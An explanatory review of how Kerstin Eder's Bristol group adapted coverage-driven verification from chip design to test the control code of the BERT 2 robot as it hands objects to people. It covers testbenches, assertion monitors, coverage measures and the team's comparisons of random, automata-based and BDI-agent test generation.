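# Kerstin Eder's coverage-driven verification of robots that assist humans

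## The method from chip design and the robot it was applied to

Coverage-driven verification (CDV) tests a design in simulation. Software generates the tests and checks the responses, and measurements of what the tests have exercised guide the choice of further tests. Chip makers use CDV to find mistakes before manufacturing. In Bristol in 2015 and 2016, Kerstin Eder, Dejanira Araiza-Illan, David Western and Tony Pipe used it to test the control code of BERT 2, a humanoid torso that picks up an object and hands it to a person.

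Such a robot raises a safety problem that older industrial robots mostly avoid. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) point out that factories keep people safe mainly by separating them from robots or by limiting the robots' speed and force. A robot that hands someone a table leg can't be kept apart from that person. Speed limits still help, but they don't ensure that the robot lets go at the right moment. Grigore, Eder and colleagues (2011) had already encountered this problem in *Towards safe human-robot interaction*, with a robot that served drinks. Its release had to be both safe and useful, since a robot that never let go would avoid spills but fail to serve the drink.

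Model checking is one way to check the software behind such a decision. A program explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system and either establishes that a stated property holds in all of them or returns a run that breaks it. But thirty yes-or-no variables already allow more than a billion combinations, so whoever builds the model has to leave out most of the physical detail of sensors and moving arms. The result holds only for the simplified model, so "most of the world is thus not covered," as Eder quoted Yaron Kashai of the chip-design software company Cadence in *Practical Techniques for Verification and Validation of Robots*.

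Trials with the physical robot leave nothing out, but researchers can run few of them. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* that such trials often need volunteers, safety assessments and expensive equipment. Simulation, the middle option, can run the robot's real code many times in a fairly detailed world. It can't cover every possible situation, so somebody has to choose which ones to try, and CDV is a method for choosing them.

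The work was part of Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, a project that ran from April 2013 to October 2016 with British public research funding. Eder, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol who had already worked on test generation for chips, was its principal investigator at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Araiza-Illan and Western worked in the same university's computer science department, and Pipe at the University of the West of England, which runs the laboratory jointly with Bristol. The project also had teams at Liverpool and Hertfordshire. The plan on its website, RoboSafe, was to combine formal verification (mathematical methods that include model checking), simulation and user studies, so that each could make up for some of what the others miss. CDV was the simulation part. The four researchers formed the kind of team Eder described in *Project aims to make robots more trustworthy*,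 where she told eeNews Europe that safety assurance "requires collaboration of verification experts with roboticists".

### Why a method for chips might suit robots

The case for applying the method to robots starts with the similar structure of chips and robot software. A chip consists of many blocks that all work at once and affect one another. In robot software, one module handles the sensors, another plans the arm's path, another drives the motors, and the high-level program has to cope with whatever they send it, whenever they send it. Araiza-Illan and colleagues thought it natural to ask whether techniques that work for chips could also work for robot software.

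In their follow-up paper, *Model-Based, Coverage-Driven Verification and Validation* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues report that the chip industry had used CDV for more than a decade, on designs with billions of transistors. In a workshop talk the same year, *Theorem Proving and Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder advised more generally learning from areas where verification techniques are mature.

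The method is mature in chip design. In Hollander (2015), *Some good comments I got lately about requirements*, Yoav Hollander, a verification engineer whom the Bristol team thanked for discussions, called coverage-driven verification (CDV) "the bread-and-butter of hardware verification". He was also looking at how to extend it to other complex systems. Bennett and Eder (2025), in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, put the share of real chip projects that use coverage-directed test generation, the core of the method, at about 70%. Chip projects also use model checking, but mostly on single blocks of a chip, because it does not scale to complex designs.

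The argument from concurrency is looser, because it fits the robot as a whole better than it fits the code under test. That code is a single program that moves through one state at a time, and the parts that are active at once are mostly outside it: the sensors, the arm and the person. This makes the likeness to a chip weaker, though the argument may still hold, since the tests work by varying what those parts do.

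Chip designers write in specialised languages, and a popular one, SystemVerilog, has built-in constructs for measuring coverage. Robot code is usually written in Python or C++. Araiza-Illan and colleagues found no practical verification tool for either language, so they had to assemble their own from open-source parts and custom programs.

### From a verification plan to a new test

Engineers measure coverage because even a small chip design can have too many possible inputs to test every one. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), a post on Hollander's blog, gives the example of an arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. Its 66 bits of input allow about 7 × 10^19 cases, and a simulator running a billion cases a second would need more than two thousand years to get through them.

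If the budget is instead a million runs and the generator draws numbers uniformly at random, the chance that a given operand is ever zero is about 1 in 4,300. Zero is one of the first values an engineer would check for a bug. So the engineer lists groups of cases that might behave differently, such as zero, the largest number and small negative numbers, and steers the generator towards each group. Coverage is the count of how often each group is tested. One test per group is rarely enough, because the group only identifies where to test more thoroughly, and each test should use new values.

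The procedure is broadly the same for a robot. It begins with a verification plan, which sets out the requirements, what the team will measure as coverage, and how the team plans to achieve that coverage. The team then builds a testbench, the software around the code under test, from four components.

The *test generator* produces the tests, largely by pseudorandom choice. A pseudorandom sequence looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed, so an engineer can replay a failed test exactly by reusing its seed, or get a new test by changing it. Many tests generated this way reveal little, such as those in which the person never activates the robot. To avoid these, engineers write constraints that fix some steps in advance and leave the rest to chance. Writing good constraints takes skill and knowledge of the system, and according to Bennett and Eder an industrial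 generator for chips can have over a thousand. Tests can also come from a model of the robot and the person, either by exploring it with a model checker or by running it as BDI agents (programs that choose plans from beliefs, desires and intentions).

The *driver* turns each test into inputs for the code under test. For the step "the person signals readiness", for example, it has to send the right message at the right moment, move the simulated hand and supply the matching sensor readings. It runs alongside the robot's code and can wait for the robot to respond before taking the next step.

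The *checker* watches the responses using assertion monitors, small state machines that wait for a triggering event and then report whether a requirement held. The monitors are independent of any particular test, so they apply to every test, including one that no engineer would have written. In the older practice of directed testing, an engineer writes each test by hand with its own checks inside it. Eder noted that this adds upkeep with every test, requires rework whenever the design changes, and gives poor coverage of the cases nobody thought of.

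Finally, the *coverage collector* records what the tests have reached, whether that means lines of code, requirements or combinations of human and robot behaviour.

A coverage hole is an item that no test has reached. The engineer studies the hole and tries to fill it. Running more pseudorandom tests may be enough. If it isn't, the engineer can add a constraint or derive a test from a model, and can write a directed test as a last resort. Then the whole set of tests runs again. Researchers have tried to automate this feedback loop with machine learning, but Araiza-Illan and colleagues expected engineers to keep doing much of the work. Experience with chips suggests that the work gets harder as it goes on. Bennett and Eder describe the last tenth of the coverage points as often the hardest, because they tend to be rare corner cases, while a growing share of tests adds nothing new.

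More tests are not always the right response, though. According to Araiza-Illan and colleagues, a hole in coverage or a failed check may also reveal a bug in the code, a wrongly formulated requirement, or a testbench too limited to exercise or observe what the code can do. If no test ever makes the robot give up waiting for a person, for example, every simulated person might have been prompt, the code might contain a loop with no exit, the time limit in the requirement might be wrong, or the simulation might stop before the limit expires. The coverage figure is the same in all four cases, so somebody has to investigate. This seems a good reason to keep an engineer in the loop even if automatic feedback worked better than it does.

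Filling every coverage hole also doesn't prove the code correct, because a kind of situation the engineer forgot to list will never show up as a hole.

### BERT 2 and the handover

BERT 2 (Bristol Elumotion Robot Torso) is an upper-body humanoid that the Bristol laboratory developed to study how people and robots communicate through speech, gaze and gesture. The handover is one step in a task in which the robot and a person assemble a table.

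Before it lets go of an object, the robot takes three yes-or-no readings. The gaze reading is yes if the person's head points towards the object, the pressure reading is yes if the person has taken hold of it, and the location reading is yes if the person's hand is at the object. A motion-tracking system supplies the gaze and location readings, and the physical robot infers pressure from small changes in the position of its fingers. Together they form the gaze, pressure and location (GPL) reading, which has eight possible values. The robot may let go only if all three readings are yes.

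The code under test is the high-level control program that runs this exchange. It is a hand-written Python program that does not learn. Araiza-Illan and colleagues counted 209 statements in it in their first paper and 212 in the second. It has the form of a state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a fixed set of states and has rules for moving to the next:

1. The arm moves to its starting position with the gripper open.
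2. The program waits for the person's activation signal. If none comes in time, it ends.
3. The arm moves to the object, the gripper closes, and the arm carries the object towards the person.
4. The robot announces that the handover is starting.
5. The program waits for the person to signal readiness, and again ends if it waits too long.
6. It reads the sensors until it has all three readings or runs out of time, in which case it ends.
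7. If all three readings are good, it goes on to release. If any is bad, it ends with the object still in the robot's grip.
8. The gripper opens, and the program waits two seconds before it ends.

A handover can end in release, refusal or timeout, and the program can time out at three points. With the physical robot, the person gave signals by speaking, and a human operator passed them on by pressing a key. The team therefore did not test speech recognition in simulation or in the later trials with people.

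The simulator consists of two open-source systems. ROS, the Robot Operating System, lets separate modules exchange messages, and Gazebo simulates the physics. Another package, MoveIt, plans the arm's movements. The control program runs in the simulator as it would on the robot. This is a large advantage over model checking, where a simplified model may not match the code.

The simulated world around the program is much cruder. The person is a floating head and one hand, and in the 2015 work the sensors never err, although Webster and colleagues note that the real ones sometimes do. Passing a test in this simulator therefore shows that the program responds properly to correct readings, but not what happens when the robot wrongly classifies a distracted person as attentive.

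In a typical test, the simulated person activates the robot, lets two seconds pass, waits for the announcement, signals readiness, pauses for half a second, and then looks at the object and takes hold of it. The person can look at the object in a range of ways, so the generator picks a particular offset, distance and angle of the head each time.

### The cost of the testbench

Araiza-Illan and colleagues call the setup effort the main drawback of their method. A team using CDV must build a generator, a driver, a set of monitors and a coverage collector before it can run the first useful test, while an engineer who writes directed tests by hand gets results early. Building all of this can look like a lot of work for a program of 210 statements.

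They reply that the testbench speeds up the rest of the work once it is in place, and that it suits systems that face many varied situations in which some important events are rare, such as a person reaching for the object and then looking away at the wrong moment. Hand-written tests tend to miss such events because nobody thinks of them, and purely random tests may need an impractical number of runs to hit them. The second paper adds that a team can often reuse a testbench for other scenarios, which spreads the initial effort.

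The reply is plausible, but it relies on experience from chip design. Neither paper reports how long the testbench took to build, or compares that with the time a team would need to write directed tests for the same handover. Chip makers can also spread the effort over many projects by using standard languages and shared components, much of which a robotics group in 2015 had to make for itself. Bennett and Eder also observe that coverage-directed tests on chips are often longer and less targeted than an expert's, and use more simulation to reach the same result.

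## Simulated tests of the handover

Araiza-Illan and colleagues first checked the handover code against five requirements. They drew these from the international safety standard for robotic assistants and from the earlier study of the drinks-serving robot:

- If the gaze, pressure and location readings are all good, the robot releases the object.
- If any of the three is bad, the robot keeps hold of it.
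- The robot decides within a time limit.
- Every handover ends in a release, a refusal or a timeout.
- The gripper does not close when the person is too close.

The first four are about which events happen and when, so a fairly simple model of the handover can represent them. The fifth depends on where a hand is, which only the simulator tracks.

### From an abstract sequence to a concrete test

Araiza-Illan and colleagues generated each test in two stages. They started with an abstract test, which lists the person's actions in order, and then made it concrete by adding times, positions and angles. They split the process to make it easier, since choosing everything at once would mean solving one large search problem.

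The generator makes a pseudorandom test by stringing together actions drawn at random from a list. For a model-based test, the team started with a model in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks). Six automata represented the robot, the person's progress through the task, the person's gaze, pressure and location, and the robot's sensors. To test a correct release, the team used UPPAAL to search for a run of the model in which all three readings are good and the robot lets go. They then deleted the robot's and the sensors' steps from that run, because the real control program has to make those decisions itself in the simulator.

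This left only the person's side of the handover, from activating the robot to taking hold of the object. The second stage fills in the numbers. The simulator counts time in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a wait of 40 steps lasts two seconds. For a good gaze, the generator picks an offset between 0.1 and 0.2, a distance between 0.5 and 0.6, and an angle from 15 up to 40, so one test might use 0.1, 0.5 and 30. It uses different ranges for a bad gaze.

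The team published the whole chain as robosafe's *testbench_v1*, including the model, the logic formulas and the scripts that turn each run of the model into a simulator input file. A mistake in the model does less harm here than in ordinary model checking because the tests run on the real code. A wrong model mostly produces tests that miss their target, which should show up in the coverage figures.

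### Formulas and monitors

The formula behind the correct-release test, slightly tidied, is

E<> (gaze good ∧ pressure good ∧ location good ∧ released)

According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, "E<> p" is true if at least one run of the model reaches a state in which p holds. The formula is therefore true if a correct release *can* happen, but the requirement is that a release *must* happen whenever the person is ready. UPPAAL has a separate operator, "-->", for such requirements. The query "ready --> released" is true only if every run that reaches the first state later reaches the second.

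If a faulty robot let go for only half of the people who were ready, it would still satisfy the E<> formula but not the stronger one. The published formula for refusal has the same weakness, because it is true if the robot can refuse when a reading is bad, even if it sometimes lets go anyway.

The weaker form is the right one for generating tests because a single run proves it, and that run becomes the test. Proving that a requirement holds in every run gives the model checker no example to return. The 2015 paper lists both requirements as true in the model, but if the team used the formulas as printed, the model checking showed only that release and refusal are both possible.

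The assertion monitors do check the "if ready, then release" requirement. The release monitor starts when the sensors signal that all three readings are good. If the robot signals a release within 3 seconds, the monitor records a pass and resets. The refusal monitor starts when any reading is bad. It records a failure if a release follows and a pass if 2 seconds go by without one. The printed formulas omit both the conditional and the time limits. The team wrote these monitors by hand and hoped to automate the step later, but a program that translated the formulas literally would produce incorrect monitors.

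The gripper monitor isn't based on a formula, because the model contains no distances. It starts whenever the control program calls the function that closes the gripper. It then reads the position of the person's hand from the simulator and records a failure if the centre of that hand is within 5 cm of the centre of the robot's hand. Because it doesn't rely on the robot's sensors, it can detect a danger that the robot cannot. However, it ignores the person's head, and it can miss a trapped finger. A human hand is about 8 cm wide, so a finger could be inside the gripper while the centres are 6 cm apart.

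### Three measures of coverage

The team measured coverage in three ways. *Code coverage* is the share of the program's statements that the tests executed. *Requirement coverage* is the share of monitors that the tests triggered, whether the robot then passed or failed. *Cross-product coverage*, which the team reported in the second round of experiments, is the share of listed combinations of human behaviour and robot outcome that the tests reached.

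The list for the handover has eleven human behaviours. In three of them, the person never activates the robot, activates it but never signals readiness, or signals readiness and then turns away from the task. The other eight are the possible GPL readings. Pairing each behaviour with each of the robot's three outcomes (release, refusal and timeout) gives 33 combinations.

Thirteen of these should be impossible if the code is correct. A robot that is still waiting for a signal can only time out, which rules out release and refusal for the first two behaviours (four pairs). The robot should not release when any reading is bad (seven pairs) or when the person has turned away (one pair), and it should not refuse when all three readings are good (one pair). The team excluded these thirteen and aimed for the other 20. That makes sense for a coverage target, since impossible pairs would keep coverage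 permanently below 100%. But nine of the thirteen are the mistakes that matter most, so the monitors have to detect them if they ever occur.

Striking out impossible pairs by hand is easy when there are 33 but harder in a more complex scene, as Lesage and Alexander (2021) found in *SASSI* with a simulated robot arm and its operator in a welding cell. Their tests covered only about 55% of the pairs of safety conditions, partly because some pairs were physically impossible, such as an operator standing at the bench and at the welder at the same time.

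Researchers at the University of York independently proposed a measure similar to cross-product coverage a few months before the first Bristol paper. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) argued that a robot can fail in situations that appear in neither its code nor its requirements. One of their examples is a delivery robot whose designers forgot about snow. Tests could execute every line of its program without revealing the problem, because no line deals with snow. They proposed listing the external situations a robot could face and counting how many the tests include. For a self-driving car, they combined 15 shapes of road junction with four kinds of road user, which gives 60 combinations to test.

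Situation coverage counts only what happens around the robot. The Bristol version also counts the robot's response, and the second round of Bristol tests shows that this can matter in practice.

### The 2015 tests

In the first round, Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 100 pseudorandom tests, 100 constrained tests and four model-based tests, one for each requirement that the model could represent. In the constrained tests, the person always activated the robot promptly and signalled readiness, and the remaining steps were chosen at random. The table shows how many tests triggered each monitor.

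| Requirement | Pseudorandom (100) | Constrained (100) | Model-based (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release if all readings are good | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No release if any reading is bad | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within the time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| End in release, refusal or timeout | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Keep the gripper open near the hand | 46 | 93 | 4 |

No monitor recorded a failure. The constraint greatly helped the robot reach the point of decision, but none of the 200 random tests led to a correct release, so the code that opens the gripper to hand over the object never ran in them. Four model-based tests triggered all five monitors. None of the four targeted the gripper monitor, but any test in which the robot picks up the object will trigger it.

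Seeing no release in 100 pseudorandom tests means that the chance of one per test is probably below about 3%, not that such tests can't reach a release. If each test has a chance *p* of producing a release, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^100, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. With a true chance of 1%, more than a third of such batches would contain no release. Medical researchers use the same calculation when a drug trial finds no case of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit at 3/*n* when there are no events in *n* trials.

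The bound is also specific to this generator, and a different one might do much better. In the constrained set, 87 tests reached the sensor readings. If each reading had been good half the time, independently of the others, about eleven of those tests would have ended in a release, and the chance of getting none would have been roughly one in 100,000. The generator must have made good readings much rarer than that. A constraint that made them more common might have closed the hole without a model, and the team acknowledged that further constraints could do so.

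The success of the four model-based tests is also less surprising than the table suggests. The team derived them from the same requirements that the monitors check, so a test that failed to trigger its monitor would have meant an error in the translation. The result shows that the translation worked and that targeted tests need far fewer runs. It doesn't show that they find more bugs, since the team found none in this round, and the count of four leaves out the work of building the model.

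In two tests of each random set, the person activated the robot so late that the simulation stopped before the monitor for "release, refusal or timeout" could reach a verdict, which the team had not planned for. The team could lengthen the simulation, change the monitor to give a verdict at the end, or dismiss such cases as trivial. The model-based tests never exposed this gap because the person always followed the protocol in those tests.

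### The 2016 tests

The second round added requirements about speed. The robot should start at restricted speed, not hit itself at high speed, and keep its hand below 250 mm/s, a threshold that Araiza-Illan and colleagues took from a standard for industrial robots. They wrote four monitors for the hand-speed limit: one for all times, one for when the robot is within 10 cm of the person, one for a collision with anything, and one for a collision with the person.

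This time the monitors recorded failures. The robot's hand exceeded the 250 mm/s speed limit, and in one model-based test the robot hit the person while moving above that speed. In two tests, both unconstrained (pseudorandom, with no steps fixed in advance), the gripper closed when the person's hand was too near.

The gripper failures are the best evidence in either paper for keeping some tests random. In the protocol, the person waits for the robot to announce the handover before reaching for the object. Tests generated from a model of the protocol will tend to have the person wait, while a random sequence can put a hand near the object as the robot picks it up. Two failures are too few to say how much more often random tests find this kind of problem, but they show that the problem can occur in the simulator.

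The collision is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the path-planning package, the speed settings or the simulation rather than in the code under test. Since the simulated person is only a head and a hand, the tests could also have missed collisions with a forearm or a shoulder. On the other hand, a real person might have stepped back and avoided the collision.

For cross-product coverage, the team ran 440 tests: 100 unconstrained, 160 model-based, and 180 model-based with added constraints. The next table is derived from their published counts.

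| Set | Tests | Human behaviours reached (of 11) | Pairs reached (of 20) | Correct releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| First model-based | 160 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Second model-based | 180 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| All | 440 | 11 | 20 | 19 |

The unconstrained tests again produced no release. In 66 of the 100, the handover ended before the robot read its sensors, usually because nobody had activated it. In the other 34, the robot got three bad readings 26 times and exactly one good reading eight times. No test had two good readings, so near misses were never covered. For example, no test had a person who was holding the object and had a hand in the right place but was looking elsewhere, so a program that wrongly ignored gaze would have passed all 100.

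The unconstrained set and the first model-based set together cover all eleven human behaviours, so a measure that counted only those behaviours would have been complete after 260 tests. Counting the robot's response as well was useful here, because five of the 20 pairs of behaviour and response were still missing. In all five, the robot times out while reading its sensors. The second model-based set covered them, and 160 of its 180 tests ended in that kind of timeout.

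However, reaching a pair once is a weak requirement. The second model-based set has by far the best coverage of the three but contains only two correct releases, against 17 in the first set. The first set adds no pair that the other two lack, so anyone choosing tests by the number of pairs alone would drop it and lose most of the tests of correct release, the one action the robot exists to perform.

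The concrete values also affected the outcome. In the first set, when the person did everything right, the robot handed over the object 17 times and timed out three times. These timeouts were safe, but the robot still failed to hand over the object.

### Coverage and the faults it finds

Tests with higher coverage don't necessarily find more faults. In 2016, the test set with the lowest cross-product coverage was the only one to expose the gripper failures. Alexander and colleagues had warned in their own proposal that a tester could tick all sixty boxes without running the case that reveals the bug.

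In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) measured how much coverage helps by planting seven faults in a program and counting how many the tests detected. They compared two generators of road maps, using 216 kinds of situation. The first generator discarded any map that repeated a situation it had already covered, while the second ran every map it made. With the same computing time, the first covered about 80% of the situations and the second 36%. Both found all seven faults, but the average map exposed 5.05 faults with the first generator and 4.50 with the second. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often test runs found a fault.

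That experiment was a weak test of the idea, because the faults were easy to find and the car had accidents in about a third of its runs even without them. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) tested whether coverage might help more with subtler faults, using a more realistic driving simulator. They made three faults from an earlier study milder. For example, the car normally reacted to an oncoming vehicle at 2.5 metres, and they changed the faulty distance from 1 metre to 1.5. They expected the coverage-guided tests to reveal more failures, but random generation still revealed more. Lesage and Alexander also found that guided search had little benefit over random search in the welding cell, though their guided searches looked for hazards and not for coverage directly.

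Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) continued work on the idea in *SCALOFT*, applying it to a simulated drone in a mine with the same open-source simulator that the Bristol team used. They defined 32 situations from five two-way choices, such as light or total darkness, and planted three faults. Each fault led to violations that their monitors caught. They didn't compare the method with random tests, so the result doesn't show whether coverage helped expose the faults.

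The York results count against assuming that a higher percentage means a safer robot. They are less damaging to the Bristol team's approach, because random driving tests already reached the situations in which the planted faults showed up, whereas random handover tests never reached a release. None of the 200 random tests from 2015 could have found a fault in the code that opens the gripper to hand over the object, however good the monitors were.

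## Comparisons of ways to generate tests

The model-based tests of 2015 reached a correct release only because someone had written a model of the handover and a logic formula for each situation. By 2016 Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder thought this manual work limited the method in practice. An engineer often has to simplify a model several times before a model checker can search it, and writing the formulas requires a good understanding of formal logic.

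Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, proposed modelling the person and the robot as BDI agents instead. In their longer version of the task, BERT 2 hands over the four legs of a table one at a time, and the person can get bored and walk away. The control program grew to 264 statements, and the simulated sensors now make mistakes, for example when a leg wobbles in the robot's grip or something blocks the view of the person's head.

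### From a belief to a test

A BDI agent has a set of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a goal, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of actions. The plan runs when its goal is active and its condition holds. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan, but a belief here is only a stored item. One agent can add a belief to another by sending it a message.

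The team used this to steer the simulated person. They added a controlling agent, which they called the meta agent, to the agents for the person, the sensors and the robot's code. A request for a table leg then works as follows:

1. The controlling agent sends the person agent the belief "leg2".
2. The person agent already has the goal of activating the robot, and its plan for that goal requires the belief "leg2". The plan can now run, and it sends the belief "leg" to the robot agent.
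3. The robot agent has been waiting. Without the belief "leg" its plan is to keep waiting, and with it the agent takes on the goal of grabbing a leg.

The software records which plans ran and in what order. It drops the robot's part, as in the automata-based method, and keeps the rest as an abstract test. In one example, the person asks for a leg, waits for the robot's signal, says they are ready and looks at the leg. The second stage then adds numbers, such as five seconds for the spoken request and a wait of at most 60 seconds.

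The team had to set four of the agents' beliefs to get a complete handover, which they found more intuitive than writing a formula. An engineer who wants to simulate a distracted person can change the belief about gaze and run the agents again.

The first trial used 138 tests from belief sets that the team chose by hand, and most of these tests reached the decision to release or refuse. For comparison, the team ran 30 pseudorandom tests, constrained so that the person never asks for a leg. None of them triggered the monitors for release, refusal or gripper closing, but this isn't evidence against random generation, because the constraint made a handover impossible.

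### Learning which beliefs to plant

Choosing beliefs by hand becomes difficult as their number grows. The table task has 38 beliefs: four for the number of legs requested, two for whether the person gets bored, and 32 for the eight possible GPL readings at each of four legs. A run could start from any of the 2^38 subsets of these beliefs, about 275 billion. At five seconds a run, trying them all would take more than 43,000 years, and most would produce no useful test because a handover needs particular actions in a particular order.

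Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, tried to automate the choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to prefer. They used a standard form called Q-learning. It keeps a table of scores Q(p, b), where p is the plan that the agents have just run and b is a belief that the controlling agent could add next. After each run the program updates the score:

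Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max Q(p′, b′)]

The new score is a weighted average of the old score and an estimate from the latest run. This estimate is the reward r plus a fraction γ of the best score available from the next plan, p′, over all beliefs b′. The learning rate α is the weight given to the estimate.

The reward depended on how many of the agents' plans had run, out of 48 for the person and 12 for the robot. The maximum measured coverage earned 100 points, coverage just below it earned 5 or 1, and poor coverage earned −100. With α at 0.1 and all scores at zero, a reward of 100 raises a score to 10. The program then picks beliefs at random but gives those with higher scores a greater chance, so a belief with a score of 10 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of zero.

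The scores settled after about 300 iterations, which took three hours. The team continued to 1,000 iterations, nine hours in total, to confirm this. But the scores would have settled whatever the program had learned, because the team multiplied the learning rate by 0.9 at every iteration. By the hundredth iteration, a reward of 100 would change a score of zero by less than 0.001.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best possible scores, but this experiment didn't meet them. The program must try every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates must add up to infinity, but in the experiment they add up to 1. The belief sets that Q-learning found may still have been good, but the evidence for that has to come from the tests they produced.

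| How the team chose the tests | Tests | Triggered the release monitor | Gripper closed too near the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Pseudorandom actions, no agents | 100 | 1 | 20 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that the learning version "clearly outperforms existing approaches" in coverage, variety of tests and automation. The case for automation is fairly good, because 18% of tests reached a release with learning, compared with 7% with random beliefs, and nobody had to pick the sets of beliefs. But people still had to write the agents, design the rewards and require every set to start with a request for one to four legs.

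The claim about coverage is weaker. All three ways of choosing beliefs reached the same maximum code coverage, and hand-chosen beliefs reached a release in 66% of tests. More releases aren't necessarily better, since the program was rewarded for covering plans and one release is enough to execute the relevant code. But each further release is a test of new timings and positions, and one of the 91 in the hand-chosen set came too late. The learned tests found no such failure, but if late releases were equally common in both sets, the learned tests' 24 attempts had only about a one in four chance of finding one.

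The Bristol group later described the experiment more cautiously. In the talk *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Eder said that any comparison has to include the effort of learning the belief sets. The University of Bristol's *Towards machine learning techniques for coverage-directed test generation* calls the research preliminary and says that using such a system in industry is difficult and takes significant engineering expertise.

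### BDI agents and automata on two tasks

In their first trial of BDI agents, Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared the agents with automata only on code coverage for the handover part of the task. They reused the automata-based results from 2015, and both methods reached high coverage. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compares the methods more fully, using pseudorandom tests as a baseline, with 160 tests per method on the table assembly and 50 per method on a home-care task.

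In the home-care task, a mobile robot called TIAGo looks after a person with limited mobility in a simulated flat. It brings food to the table, clears the table, and checks the fridge door and the taps. A small dog also lives there, and the robot should stop if its laser scanner detects anything within 20 cm. The control program has 265 lines, almost the same number as the table program.

BDI tests reached the highest code coverage on both tasks, with an accumulated 92% on the table assembly and 86% in the flat. They tied with the automata on cross-product coverage. The team sorted about 6,500 combinations of human and robot behaviour in the table task into 14 groups. Both model-based methods reached all 14, while pseudorandom tests reached 11. In the flat, all three methods reached all six groups. The groups are broad, so tests that reached all of them still left most individual combinations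 unexamined.

The comparison of coverage wasn't entirely even. For the table task, the team wrote 91 logic properties by hand to generate the automata-based tests. For the BDI tests, they then set constraints on the agents' beliefs by hand, rather than with reinforcement learning, to cover the same situations "and more", including rare events such as four correct handovers. Some of the BDI tests' advantage in code coverage may therefore come from the choice of targets and not from the agents.

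The clearest difference was in the effort of building the models.

| | Table assembly: automata | Table assembly: BDI | Home care: automata | Home care: BDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling time (hours, approx.) | 10.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Lines in the model | 725 | 348 | 722 | 131 |
| Seconds to generate a test | 0.001 to 33.36 | 5 | 0.001 to 2.775 | 1 |

Modelling each task with agents took a little over half as long as with automata. The times include debugging the models, but it's unclear from the paper whether they include writing the logic properties. If they don't, the real saving was larger. However, the figures appear to come from a single roboticist with similar training in both tools, and another person might find automata easier. The time to generate a test matters less, because a table test could then run in the simulator for up to 300 seconds.

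Newer tools may also change this comparison. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) extends UPPAAL so that a user can build models and specify properties in dialogue with a language model, while UPPAAL still does the checking. This reduces the manual work that led the Bristol team away from automata, though a language model could presumably help write BDI plans too.

### The violations each method found

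Araiza-Illan and colleagues also concluded that BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations of the requirements. The table shows how many of each method's 160 table-assembly tests recorded a failure. No test violated the other two requirements, which concerned joint speed and always either releasing or discarding a leg.

| Requirement | Pseudorandom | Automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
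| Decide within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Don't release it if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't close the gripper near the hand | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The team's conclusion depends on the two failures of the third requirement, which only BDI tests found. A robot that lets go when the person isn't ready could drop a table leg, so these failures would be important even though automata-based tests found more failures overall.

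It isn't clear that the robot wrongly let go in either test, though. The requirement is that a leg "shall not be released" when any of the three readings is bad, and it sets no time limit. Yet the paper attributes the failures of all three release requirements to the robot sometimes not deciding in time. A robot that hasn't decided hasn't released the leg, so it would satisfy the requirement as written. The refusal monitor from 2015 would also have passed it, since that monitor recorded a failure only if a release followed.

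The 2016 monitor may have been stricter than the written requirement and also failed the robot for refusing late. The two failures would then be further cases of the slow decision that both other methods had already found. Otherwise, the robot did let go at the wrong time, and the paper's explanation is wrong for those two tests. The team published its test results, so someone could check this in the logs.

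Even if both were wrongful releases, two cases are too few to rank the methods. If all three methods had been equally likely to produce them, both would have come from the BDI tests about one time in nine. The automata-based tests also gave the robot more chances to make this mistake, since they triggered the monitor 97 times, compared with 65 for the BDI tests.

The difference is much larger for the gripper, and it favours pseudorandom tests. There were 31 failures in pseudorandom tests, four in tests generated with BDI agents and two in those generated with automata, although the pseudorandom tests triggered the gripper monitor least often. The team classed this as a safety requirement and the other three in the table as functional. Pseudorandom tests also failed more often in the earlier experiment with reinforcement learning, at 20% compared with 8 to 10% for agent-based tests.

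As in the earlier handover tests, the likely reason is that a simulated person who follows the protocol waits before reaching out. The team valued the agents for this realistic behaviour, but real people sometimes reach too early. An engineer could add a plan for an impatient person, but only if they anticipated that behaviour.

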